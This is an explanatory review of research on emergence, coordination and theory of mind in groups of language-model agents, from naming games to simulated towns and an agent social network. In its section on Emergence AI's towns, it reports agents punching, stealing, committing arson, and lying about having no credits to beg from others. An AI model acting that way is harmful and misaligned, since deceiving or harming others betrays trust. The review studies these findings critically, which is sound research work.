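# Emergent coordination and theory of mind in groups of language-model agents

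## What do emergence, coordination and theory of mind mean for language-model agents?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent is a language model that a second program runs in a loop. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this second program the harness. The harness gives the model a text describing its situation, extracts an action or message from the reply, works out what happens next, and includes the result in the next text.

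Since about 2023, researchers have put several language-model agents into a shared game, a joint task or a simulated town and watched what the group does. Some groups settle on common habits that nobody gave them, and some agents write sentences about what the others are probably thinking. To describe this, researchers have borrowed "emergence" from the study of complex systems, "coordination" from game theory and "theory of mind" from psychology. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that terms for human social life can suggest more than a simulation warrants, so it helps to start with what happens in the simulation.

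### One round of an experiment

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game that is about as simple as these experiments get. The standard set-up has 24 agents, all copies of one model, and a pool of ten letters that serve as "names". (The models were versions of Llama and Claude from before 2025.) A single interaction goes like this:

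1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. It assembles a prompt for each. The prompt contains the rules, the payoffs (plus 100 points for both players if their names match, minus 50 for both if they don't) and the aim of collecting points. Then comes a memory of the agent's last five interactions: its own choice, the partner's choice, whether they matched, and the score. The ten letters follow in a freshly shuffled order.
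3. Each model returns a letter, without access to the other's choice.
4. The program compares the letters, updates both scores and both memories, and draws the next pair.

The model keeps nothing between calls. An agent's only memory is the text that the program puts in the prompt, so an experimenter can read the agent's entire past, shorten it or replace it with an invented one. Psychologists can't do this with human subjects. It also matters that the prompt never mentions a population and that no payoff depends on the whole group agreeing.

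In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) sent teams of three agents through five connected rooms to defuse coloured bombs, using the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each agent starts with different wire cutters. In each round it can move, inspect a bomb or cut a wire, and it can also send a text message to the whole team. If it tries something impossible, such as inspecting a bomb in an empty room, the program returns an error message. An agent observes only the contents of its own room, so it learns what a teammate found elsewhere only if the teammate reports it.

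### What the experimenter controls

The experimenter first chooses the model and whether all agents run on the same one, then the persona, a character description in the agent's prompt. One persona in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is Andrej, a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who loves classical music and mentors refugee youth in coding. The experimenter also decides whether agents can talk. Li's agents send messages, Ashery's learn about each other only through past choices, and Riedl's can't observe one another. The experimenter also sets the group size and the length of the memory.

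Temperature needs more explanation. A language model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score *z*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at *T* = 1, 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and every time at *T* = 0.

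This matters a great deal for groups of copies. In Riedl's game, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Ten identical agents with identical prompts at temperature zero will all pick the same number, so their sum is always a multiple of ten, and they can't reach a target of 203 unless at least one agent picks a different number. In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, Riedl found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each extra group member lowered them by about 8%.

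The wording of the prompt is also a setting, and it is easy to overlook. Riedl's main prompts include a recommended search strategy (guess the midpoint of the remaining range), and one version adds an instruction to consider what roles the others might be playing and to complement them. Agents that then take complementary roles are at least partly following instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the related problem that a multi-agent system's success may result from the collaboration, the role prompts, the rules of exchange, or just the extra computation that several agents use.

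### Coordination and cooperation

Coordination means that agents choose actions that fit together, whether or not their interests conflict. The naming game, reduced to two letters, is an example of pure coordination. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

| | B plays Q | B plays M |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Q** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| **A plays M** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

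Nobody has any reason to cheat here. Q and M are equally good, and the only difficulty is choosing the same one. If everyone in a group comes to expect Q, Q is a convention. Players with no shared past can sometimes still match by picking the option that stands out, which is called a focal point in game theory.

Cooperation is a different problem because an agent has to give up a gain of its own for a better joint result. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with illustrative numbers.

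| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two agents who reason this way earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

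If A could predict B's move perfectly, that would solve the naming game. It wouldn't change A's choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because A does better by defecting whatever B does. Questions about reasoning over other minds therefore come up mostly in coordination games. Many games combine the problem of predicting the other player with a conflict of interest. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both players want to attend the same concert, but each prefers a different one.

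Skill at cooperation doesn't carry over to coordination. Van Duijn and colleagues reviewed studies mostly of models from before 2025 and conclude that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly. Coordinating doesn't always mean acting alike. In Riedl's guessing game, the agents succeed by acting differently in ways that complement each other.

### Emergence

For most of this research, emergence can be defined as a group-level pattern that arises from local interactions and that nobody specified for the group in advance. In the naming game, for example, each reward concerns only two players, yet every agent in Ashery's populations ended up producing the same letter.

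This notion of emergence is weak and implies nothing about minds. Ashery and colleagues compared their populations with a minimal mathematical model of the game, whose "agents" only record past plays and guess from them. The model reproduces the same shift from disorder to consensus. Riedl explicitly makes the same point about synergy, which is information that agents carry jointly and none carries alone. Synergy also appears in simple reinforcement learners and models of contagion, so finding it is not a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

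Some authors mean more by "emergence". The survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent collective intelligence as the appearance of new abilities that no single agent can achieve. This is much harder to establish because it requires comparing the group with what one agent can do alone, and Riedl makes no such claim. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scale that runs from the intended function of a machine whose parts have fixed roles, through weak emergence, in which the state of the system feeds back on its components, to strong emergence, in which entirely new systems appear on several levels. The naming game is an example of weak emergence, because the more agents use a letter, the more often their partners pick it up. Researchers also use "emergent" in a sense unrelated to groups, for an ability that appears in a single model without anyone having trained the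 model for it.

The "nobody specified in advance" part of the weak definition is hard to apply to language models, because their training text describes greetings, taxes, elections and party invitations at length. Van Duijn and colleagues speak of a thin line between emergence and retrieval, because agents that converge on a norm may have arrived at it through their interaction, or the norm may already have been in the model.

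### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as wanting, knowing or believing, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the person wanted and knew. But they acknowledged that she might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life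 in a cage, or picking what she herself would do there, and neither requires inferring what someone else knows. The first of these objections is now raised almost unchanged about language models, which may be completing a story that occurs many times in their training data.

Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none at the time that they understand false beliefs.

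Researchers often test theory of mind with false beliefs because true ones make a poor test. If a person is right about where an object is, anyone who knows its location can predict where the person will look without considering what the person believes. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, therefore told children aged three to nine a story in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out. They then asked where Maxi would look for it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, none of the children aged three to four correctly pointed to the first cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

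Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the test its best-known form in 1985, in a study of autistic children. Bloom and German (2000) call this story of Sally and Anne the standard version of the task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that to reach it, a child has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Experimenters usually add two control questions, where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, to identify children who have lost track of the story.

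A first-order question asks what someone believes, such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" A second-order question asks what someone believes about another person's belief, such as "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?" In the basic story, the answer to both is "the basket", so a child can get the second-order question right without considering Anne. The answers differ if Sally peeks through the window and sees the marble go into the box without Anne noticing. Sally then thinks the marble is in the box, while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. People can nest more beliefs in this way, though Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit at about four.

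Li and colleagues asked such questions during a task. Whenever an agent acted, they asked it whether a particular teammate knew the result. If Alpha found Bomb 3 in Room 5, for example, Bravo might know from being in the room, from an earlier visit or from a message. Otherwise, Alpha should answer that Bravo doesn't know, even though Alpha does. Human annotators with access to the full record decided which answers were right.

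For language-model agents, theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, knowledge, desires or intentions to them. This definition concerns performance and leaves open the disputed question of whether anything inside a model counts as a belief. An agent may answer every question in the Sally-Anne false-belief test correctly and still play a game as though its partner had no beliefs.

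### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose 24 agents end up producing the same letter. One possible explanation is that they learned to coordinate by working out what the others expected. This explanation combines three claims: that the group coordinated, that the interaction caused it, and that the agents reasoned about each other's minds.

To show coordination, a researcher compares how often the agents match with how often they would match by chance, which can be high. If two agents choose independently, without interacting, and each picks letter *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, they match with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². With ten equally likely letters, that is 10%. If both agents pick the same favourite 90% of the time, it is at least 81%.

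A high rate of matching is therefore not enough to identify its cause. In one case reported by Ashery and colleagues, agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, and the population converged on A. But agents with empty memories already picked A overwhelmingly, so the convergence came mostly from the model's prior preference. To attribute matching to interaction, a researcher needs a comparison that removes the interaction, such as the same agents without memories, or a shuffled baseline, which rearranges the records so that no agent is lined up with its actual partners.

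Reasoning about minds is harder to establish than emergence or coordination. An agent can do well in the naming game by repeating a letter that worked and copying its partner's letter after a mismatch, with no notion that the partner expects anything. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, isn't conclusive evidence, because the prompt may have asked for such reasoning. One of Riedl's agents wrote that others might pick 9 or 10, in which case its own 8 would cover the lower part of the range, but its prompt had told it to think about what others might guess. Such reasoning doesn't guarantee coordination either. Riedl reports that agents running on the model Qwen3 could get caught in endless loops of deliberation, some of them over what the other agents were thinking. Better evidence comes from games built like the Sally-Anne story, in which the partner believes something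 that the agent knows to be false, and the agent's best move depends on the partner's belief.

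## What happens in simulated towns and online communities of agents?

Simulated towns differ from controlled games about as much as any setting in this research. The agents walk around, talk to whoever they meet and plan their own days. This freedom produces good stories but makes it much harder to work out why anything happened.

### Smallville and the Valentine's Day party

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) started the genre with Smallville, a cartoon town of 25 agents. All of them ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are dated, but the design still matters.

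Two days of town life were too much text for the model to read at once. Park and colleagues therefore kept each agent's past outside the model, in a memory stream: a time-stamped list of plain sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Before each decision, the program scores every memory and puts the best ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for each game hour since it last retrieved that memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). To score relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. It rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

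Retrieval alone gives the model only raw observations. So two or three times a day, once enough important things have happened, the program gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for big questions they could answer. The program then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for conclusions, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research. It adds these reflections to the memory stream. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1, so the model sketches the day in five to eight chunks and then splits them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

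When one agent in Smallville notices another, the program looks up what the first agent remembers about their relationship and adds a summary to its prompt. This is one reason agents take their neighbours into account.

The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party in a town simulated by Park and colleagues. They gave every agent a paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances. They also gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold the party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Without further scripting, Isabella invited customers, Maria helped decorate and asked Klaus to come, and five agents turned up.

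The best-supported finding is that news spread between agents. At the start only Isabella knew about the party, and after two game days 13 of the 25 agents did. News of Sam's run for mayor, which the researchers had also planted, went from one agent to eight. Park and colleagues checked the memory of every agent that claimed to know and found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

The evidence for coordination is weaker. Twelve agents were invited to the party, and seven stayed away. Three cited other commitments, while four said they were interested but never made plans to go. Park and colleagues don't report a comparison town without a party, and agents regularly went to Hobbs Cafe anyway, so it's unclear how many would have been there at five o'clock without one. The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, including a Shakespeare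 reading and a networking event, and Park and colleagues suspect this came from the model's training to follow instructions. Another agent, Tom, remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party.

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) tested larger populations, putting between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. Each agent has about ten modules running in parallel, and a central controller keeps its words consistent with its actions. Altera reports that the agents took up specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. In a smaller test, a chef agent with limited food gave more to the characters it judged to be fond of the chef. In another, agents tracked how others felt about them, and lost this ability when Altera switched off their "social awareness" module. This is decent evidence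 that the module works, but it also means that the designers built in the attention to others' feelings.

### Emergence AI's five towns

The towns that made the news in 2026 come from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A later paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes the design in detail.

Each town has ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message, voting or punching someone. Agents constantly lose energy, must spend credits to recharge, and die permanently if their energy reaches zero. A town hall proposal can change the rules or remove a resident, and it passes if 70% of all agents support it. Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. These were all cheap models, not their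 makers' flagships.

The table shows the state of each town after fifteen days, or when its last agent died. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, as counted in the blog post.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | few proposals |
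| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | close to 55% in favour |

The press mostly reported these figures correctly, but Fortune (2026) wrote that 332 votes went in favour of the 58 proposals. The total number of votes was 332, of which about 325 were in favour.

A bigger problem is that the company's two accounts disagree. The blog post counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues break down 237. Their breakdown attributes 28 fires to the agent Flora, but elsewhere the same paper puts the number at 56. The most active town in voting was Claude's according to the blog post, but the mixed town according to the paper. Different counting rules may explain some of this, but a reader can't tell how much.

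### What the prompts suggested

All agents have a need called Influence, which they have to keep topped up. Their prompt lists ways to do so: getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post, or asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions such as punching and intimidation. This is followed by a reminder that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Despite the title, agents with the role of "conflict mediator" are told to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools on purpose, to create moral dilemmas. That is a legitimate design, but agents that punch each other in this town got the idea from their prompt.

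The same goes for the orderly behaviour. On its first day, Claude's town adopted an "Inaction Tax" that took credits from stagnant agents. Flora proposed the tax, and Flora's role description includes an instruction to push for taxes and penalties and a statement that the economy should punish inaction. The tax therefore barely meets the definition of emergence used so far, which is a pattern that nobody specified in advance.

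Even the 98% approval rate is partly due to the rules. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting often ended before the remaining agents had voted. But the prompt includes an explicit warning against voting for everything, so some of the conformity probably comes from the model.

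What the prompts can't easily explain is the difference between the towns, because the roles, tools and rules were the same everywhere. (The prompts weren't quite identical, since each one tells the agent which model it runs on.)

### One run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and their figures come from one run per town that they consider representative. They say the overall pattern held across runs, and they make no statistical claims about the models.

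Ten agents in one town react to each other, so the town counts as one observation rather than ten. In Grok's town, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back within the minute, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations. One early punch can affect how every agent behaves afterward. The published comparison has one town per model.

If two models had the same probability *p* of ending in collapse, one town of each would still end differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is one half. With more runs, chance is much less likely to produce a clean split. If each model has four towns and four of the eight collapse, only two of the 70 possible combinations put all the collapses on one model's side, so this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If "several" means at least four runs per model with the same ending each time, the contrast between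 Claude's town and Grok's is probably real. The company could settle this by publishing the outcome of every run.

Even then, the result would show that the models differ, but not that living together caused the difference. Testing that would take a comparison, such as putting a single Grok agent among scripted neighbours to see whether it still punches them. Grok's town had its first punches within hours, which doesn't fit well with the makers' explanation, relayed in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The headline's "to survive" doesn't fit well either, because theft is the crime that pays for energy, and only 24 of the 237 violations in the mixed town were thefts.

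Only the mixed town provides evidence about how different models affect each other. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions when living among themselves and in 0.4% when living with other models. The rate for Claude agents was zero among themselves and 0.04% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", and the blog post suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

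For Claude, the drift consists of three of 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Nobody burned down any homes in Claude's own town, so agents there had nothing to retaliate for. Kade's acts therefore look more like a response to provocation than a norm picked up from neighbours. The model also doesn't fully determine how an agent behaves. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed only three, although Anchor was the one instructed to manufacture conflict.

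The agents' lies are more relevant to theory of mind than their physical attacks. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' statements with the credit records and found 18 cases in Claude's otherwise crime-free town where an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, while it still had some. Such a message works only if the recipient believes the false claim, but the trick is very old and any large body of text contains plenty of examples. The prompt also shows each agent roughly how many credits the others have, so a sender that kept track of what others knew might have realised that they could check its claim.

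### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network with more than two million registered accounts, on which agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined whether taking part changes the agents. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction with other agents, excluding changes due to the agent's own drift or outside events.

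For the platform as a whole, they converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged each day's vectors into a centroid. Then they compared days by the similarity of their centroids and by the average similarity of individual posts. After an early burst of activity, the centroids of different days were almost identical, with a similarity close to 1, but the individual posts remained very different from each other.

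This is less paradoxical than it sounds. If every post's vector has length one, the two measures are linked by a simple equation:

average similarity of posts = similarity of centroids × |*c*ᵢ| × |*c*ⱼ|

A centroid is short when the posts point in many directions. If two days' centroids each have length 0.4, for example, the centroids could have a similarity of 1 while the average similarity between one day's posts and the other's is only 0.16. Tens of thousands of unrelated posts a day from the same models would also have a stable average, so stability isn't a sign of social life either.

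Li, Li and Zhou found that agents didn't adapt to feedback from the community or to the accounts they interacted with, which they call "interaction without influence." An agent's posts seemed to follow from its model or its initial prompt. No account stayed influential for long, and agents often made up the influential figures they referred to. Phrases kept appearing and disappearing, with no sign of a settled common vocabulary.

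So millions of agents and a lot of contact aren't enough to produce shared habits. The naming game does produce them with 24 agents, but each agent sees its recent encounters in its prompt and is rewarded for matching. Li, Li and Zhou attribute the absence of shared habits on Moltbook to the lack of a shared social memory. Their data cover only the platform's initial growth and the period just after it, so they could have missed slower changes.

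It is unclear how far people steered the accounts. Li, Li and Zhou state that all participants are agents and that no human users take part in the interaction. But their measures use the text of the posts, which doesn't show whether a person dictated a post or an agent came up with it. Somebody also has to write an agent's initial prompt, and may change it later. Human steering matters most for striking individual posts, which could be a person's joke. It also affects the negative result, since an account that ignores its neighbours may be following its owner's instructions.

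### Agents with nothing at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, accept that groups of language-model agents show emergence but argue that this means little, because very simple systems show it too. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to four rules, produces shapes that travel across the board, but this doesn't make the cells a society.

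In their view, these agents have nothing at stake. Cooperation is a problem only for someone who could do better by acting against the group, and punishing rule-breakers makes sense only among people who have something to lose. A language model learned to predict text about such people, but it gains or loses nothing from the outcomes of the situations it describes. Downes and colleagues conclude that it can imitate cooperation or the enforcement of norms but can't actually cooperate or enforce norms, however large the model or the population.

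They don't apply this argument to conventions, the spread of news or opinion dynamics. Agents without interests can display these, because they require only that agents pass things on and adjust to each other. The argument therefore doesn't undermine the naming game or the news of Isabella's party, but it casts much more doubt on the "crimes", taxes and votes in Emergence AI's towns.

Their own experiment leaves the question open. In groups of four, 540 agents drew on a common store of materials for eight periods. Some agents only read about the payoffs. Others started with a reserve of 50 units, used 20 per period to operate, and were out permanently if the reserve reached zero, so they had to withdraw an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units per period. Afterwards, the remaining agents stated how much they would withdraw for each possible level of withdrawal by the others.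 None said they would always take the maximum, whereas about 30% of people free-ride in a comparable experiment. Depending on the model, between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, although they were free to withdraw more.

Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the program granted every request in full and that the store could never run out for good, so no agent's behaviour affected any other agent. The absence of free riders is therefore unsurprising, since there was nothing to free-ride on. The bankruptcies are more informative, because those agents apparently followed the story about a scarce common resource and neglected the one real constraint. GPT-5-mini's town fits this reading, since its agents died out within a week despite a warning in capital letters in their prompt that they would die without energy. However, agents that were simply bad at managing a budget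 would produce the same results.

An agent may have a stake without meeting the conditions Downes and colleagues set. They concede that a model whose weights never change can still pursue a goal that depends on its situation. If an agent reliably protects its reserve, and harms others when that helps it do so, it can gain by acting against the group. The group then has a cooperation problem whether or not the agent feels anything. Downes and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, which they interpret as models following the incentives stated in the prompt. But an agent that follows those incentives against the group's interest leaves the others just as badly off. Their claim holds up better as a warning about simulations of people. If human cooperation depends on lifelong interests, a model may reproduce the totals for the wrong reasons and mispredict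 what people do in a new situation.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by proposing to study agent societies in their own right, without comparing them with people. They want to do this because agents are starting to buy, sell and negotiate with each other, and the resulting herding or collusion will matter whether or not it resembles the human kind. On this view, a population of agents that lacks the usual human share of free riders counts as a finding about the agents, not a failed simulation.

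Lee and colleagues agree with part of the criticism, though. They say a valid agent society needs individual objectives, common rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction for collective patterns to form, and that none exists yet. Smallville was too small, and its agents had no objectives that could conflict with one another's. But they allow an agent's objective to be its user's, so an agent that haggles over a price for someone can meet that requirement even if only the user has something to lose.

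## Can agents settle on a shared convention without a leader?

In the naming game, an agent only ever tries to match one partner at a time. This makes the game simple enough to show why a habit spreads, which a simulated town is too complex to do.

### How pairs can produce group-wide agreement

Researchers ran the naming game with simple programs long before they tried it with language models. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic rules. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. The simulation picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list.

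With four agents, a game could go like this:

| Speaker → listener | Word | Does the listener have it? | Lists of agents 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Q (invented) | no | Q / Q / – / – |
| 3 → 4 | M (invented) | no | Q / Q / M / M |
| 1 → 3 | Q | no | Q / Q / M, Q / M |
| 3 → 2 | Q | yes | Q / Q / Q / M |
| 2 → 4 | Q | no | Q / Q / Q / M, Q |
| 4 → 1 | Q | yes | Q / Q / Q / Q |

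After two pairings, half the group uses Q and half uses M. Chance breaks the tie in the fourth pairing, when agent 3 has both words and happens to say Q. If it had said M, agent 2 would have added M to its list, and either word could still have become the convention. Once agents 1, 2 and 3 have only Q, agent 4 hears Q from everyone who speaks to it, so the group settles on Q without any agent counting votes.

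### The game with language models

Ashery and colleagues used a variant that earlier researchers had designed for human players. In the set-up described earlier, with 24 agents and ten letters, both partners choose at the same time, and a record of the last five interactions replaces the word list.

The prompt presents the game as 100 rounds with a single partner called Player 2, but the five rounds in an agent's memory usually come from several partners. An agent that tried to work out Player 2's habits would therefore be combining the choices of different partners. The agents also don't write out any reasoning before they choose. The prompt tells them to think step by step, but it asks for the letter before the reason, and the program cuts off the reply after six tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves no room for the reason.

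At first, paired agents rarely choose the same letter. Several letters then remain about equally common for a while, until one quickly becomes dominant. Three of the four models settled on a shared letter by about population round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. If a population round means as many pairings as there are agents, as it does in the team's later work, that is about 360 pairings, or 30 per agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 70B agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, although two agents in a group that size rarely meet twice.

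Critics object that the models may have read about the game during training, which Ashery and colleagues dispute. Other researchers can still reproduce the agreement itself. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) reran the game with twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download), each small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, and ten of them formed conventions.

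Some of this agreement was easy because every agent in the main runs had the ten names in the same order. At least five of the models matched in all of the first twenty pairings, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many pairings. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters from the beginning, so a shared order doesn't explain their result.

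Whether a group agrees can also depend on details unrelated to the game. In Bin Tareaf's runs, Phi-3 groups formed a convention 90% of the time when the prompt gave the persona as a sentence, and never when the same persona was in a table. Llama 3.1 8B groups never formed one with a plain persona and always did with a self-interested one.

Temperature also affects how quickly a group agrees, and the effect differs between models. De Nobili and colleagues kept the classic word lists but let a model decide whether the listener accepts a word. In groups of 150, higher temperatures slowed down Llama 3.1 8B because its agents more often accepted words they didn't have and discarded their own lists. Phi-3 14B was slowest at the lowest temperature, where its agents often rejected words they did have. Their lists grew to about 34 words each, and the group still hadn't agreed after 175,000 pairings.

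### Where collective bias comes from

In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, some letters won far more often than others, even though all ten were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. The shuffling rules out list order as the cause, and the agents' initial preferences don't fully explain it either. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable preference among the ten letters on their first move, yet their groups still favoured some letters.

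Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, to find the cause. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 70B agent picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one match it repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time.

If agents always followed this rule, they would never reach a convention. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, both switch, so the number of Q players stays the same. A match changes nothing either. The group can reach agreement only if some agents depart from the rule, which agents do more often once they have more than one past round to base their choice on.

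They also favour M. Here are two histories that are identical except that Q and M have traded places:

| First round | Second round | Chance of copying the partner's latest letter |
|---|---|---|
| played M, partner played Q | played Q, partner played M | 84.8% (picks M) |
| played Q, partner played M | played M, partner played Q | 45.1% (picks Q) |

An agent that treated the letters alike would respond to both histories the same way. The difference is smaller when an agent matches once and then meets someone with the other letter. It sticks with M 15.9% of the time, but with Q only 6.4%.

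Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents pick M 56.3% of the time on their third move. This small lead then grows. If 56.3% of the group plays M, an agent playing M matches 56.3% of the time, while an agent playing Q matches only 43.7%. Agents that match nearly always repeat their letter, so more agents play M in the next round, and agents playing Q match even less often.

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents ended on M. So did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, although these agents had picked M slightly less than half the time on their first move. Of the 40 Llama 2 groups, 36 ended on M. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 groups did, which is weaker evidence of a tendency toward M because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

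Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, meaning a preference that the group shows but its members don't show when tested alone. In those individual tests, the agent's memory is empty. The figures of 84.8% and 45.1% also describe a single agent, but one with a history in its prompt. So each agent has the preference from the start, but a test of its first move doesn't detect it. The group adds the histories that bring out the preference and the feedback that amplifies it.

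Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this fact to simulate very large groups. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded how likely the model was to pick each word given each memory, then ran the game from this table without calling the model again. The results closely matched those of groups that called the model each time. The table therefore captures any effect that the agents' reasoning about their partners has on the game.

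Tests of eleven pairs of socially loaded words on four models found that a group can reverse its members' individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leans towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". For "her" and "his", agents running on different models started with nearly the same tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

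Larger groups are more predictable. GPT-4o agents have no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 that reached agreement settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72% of the time, groups of 100 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A few lucky early matches can lead a small group to settle on "White", but in a large group the luck averages out and the tilt toward "African" determines the outcome.

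### Can a minority overturn a convention?

An established convention is usually stable. To test how stable, Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always play the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that gets the rest of the group to switch to their letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
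|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that start on Q move to M by themselves. The highest threshold, 16 of 24 agents, is two-thirds of the group, whereas experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents played in a larger group with a memory of three interactions, and their figures come from three runs instead of ten.

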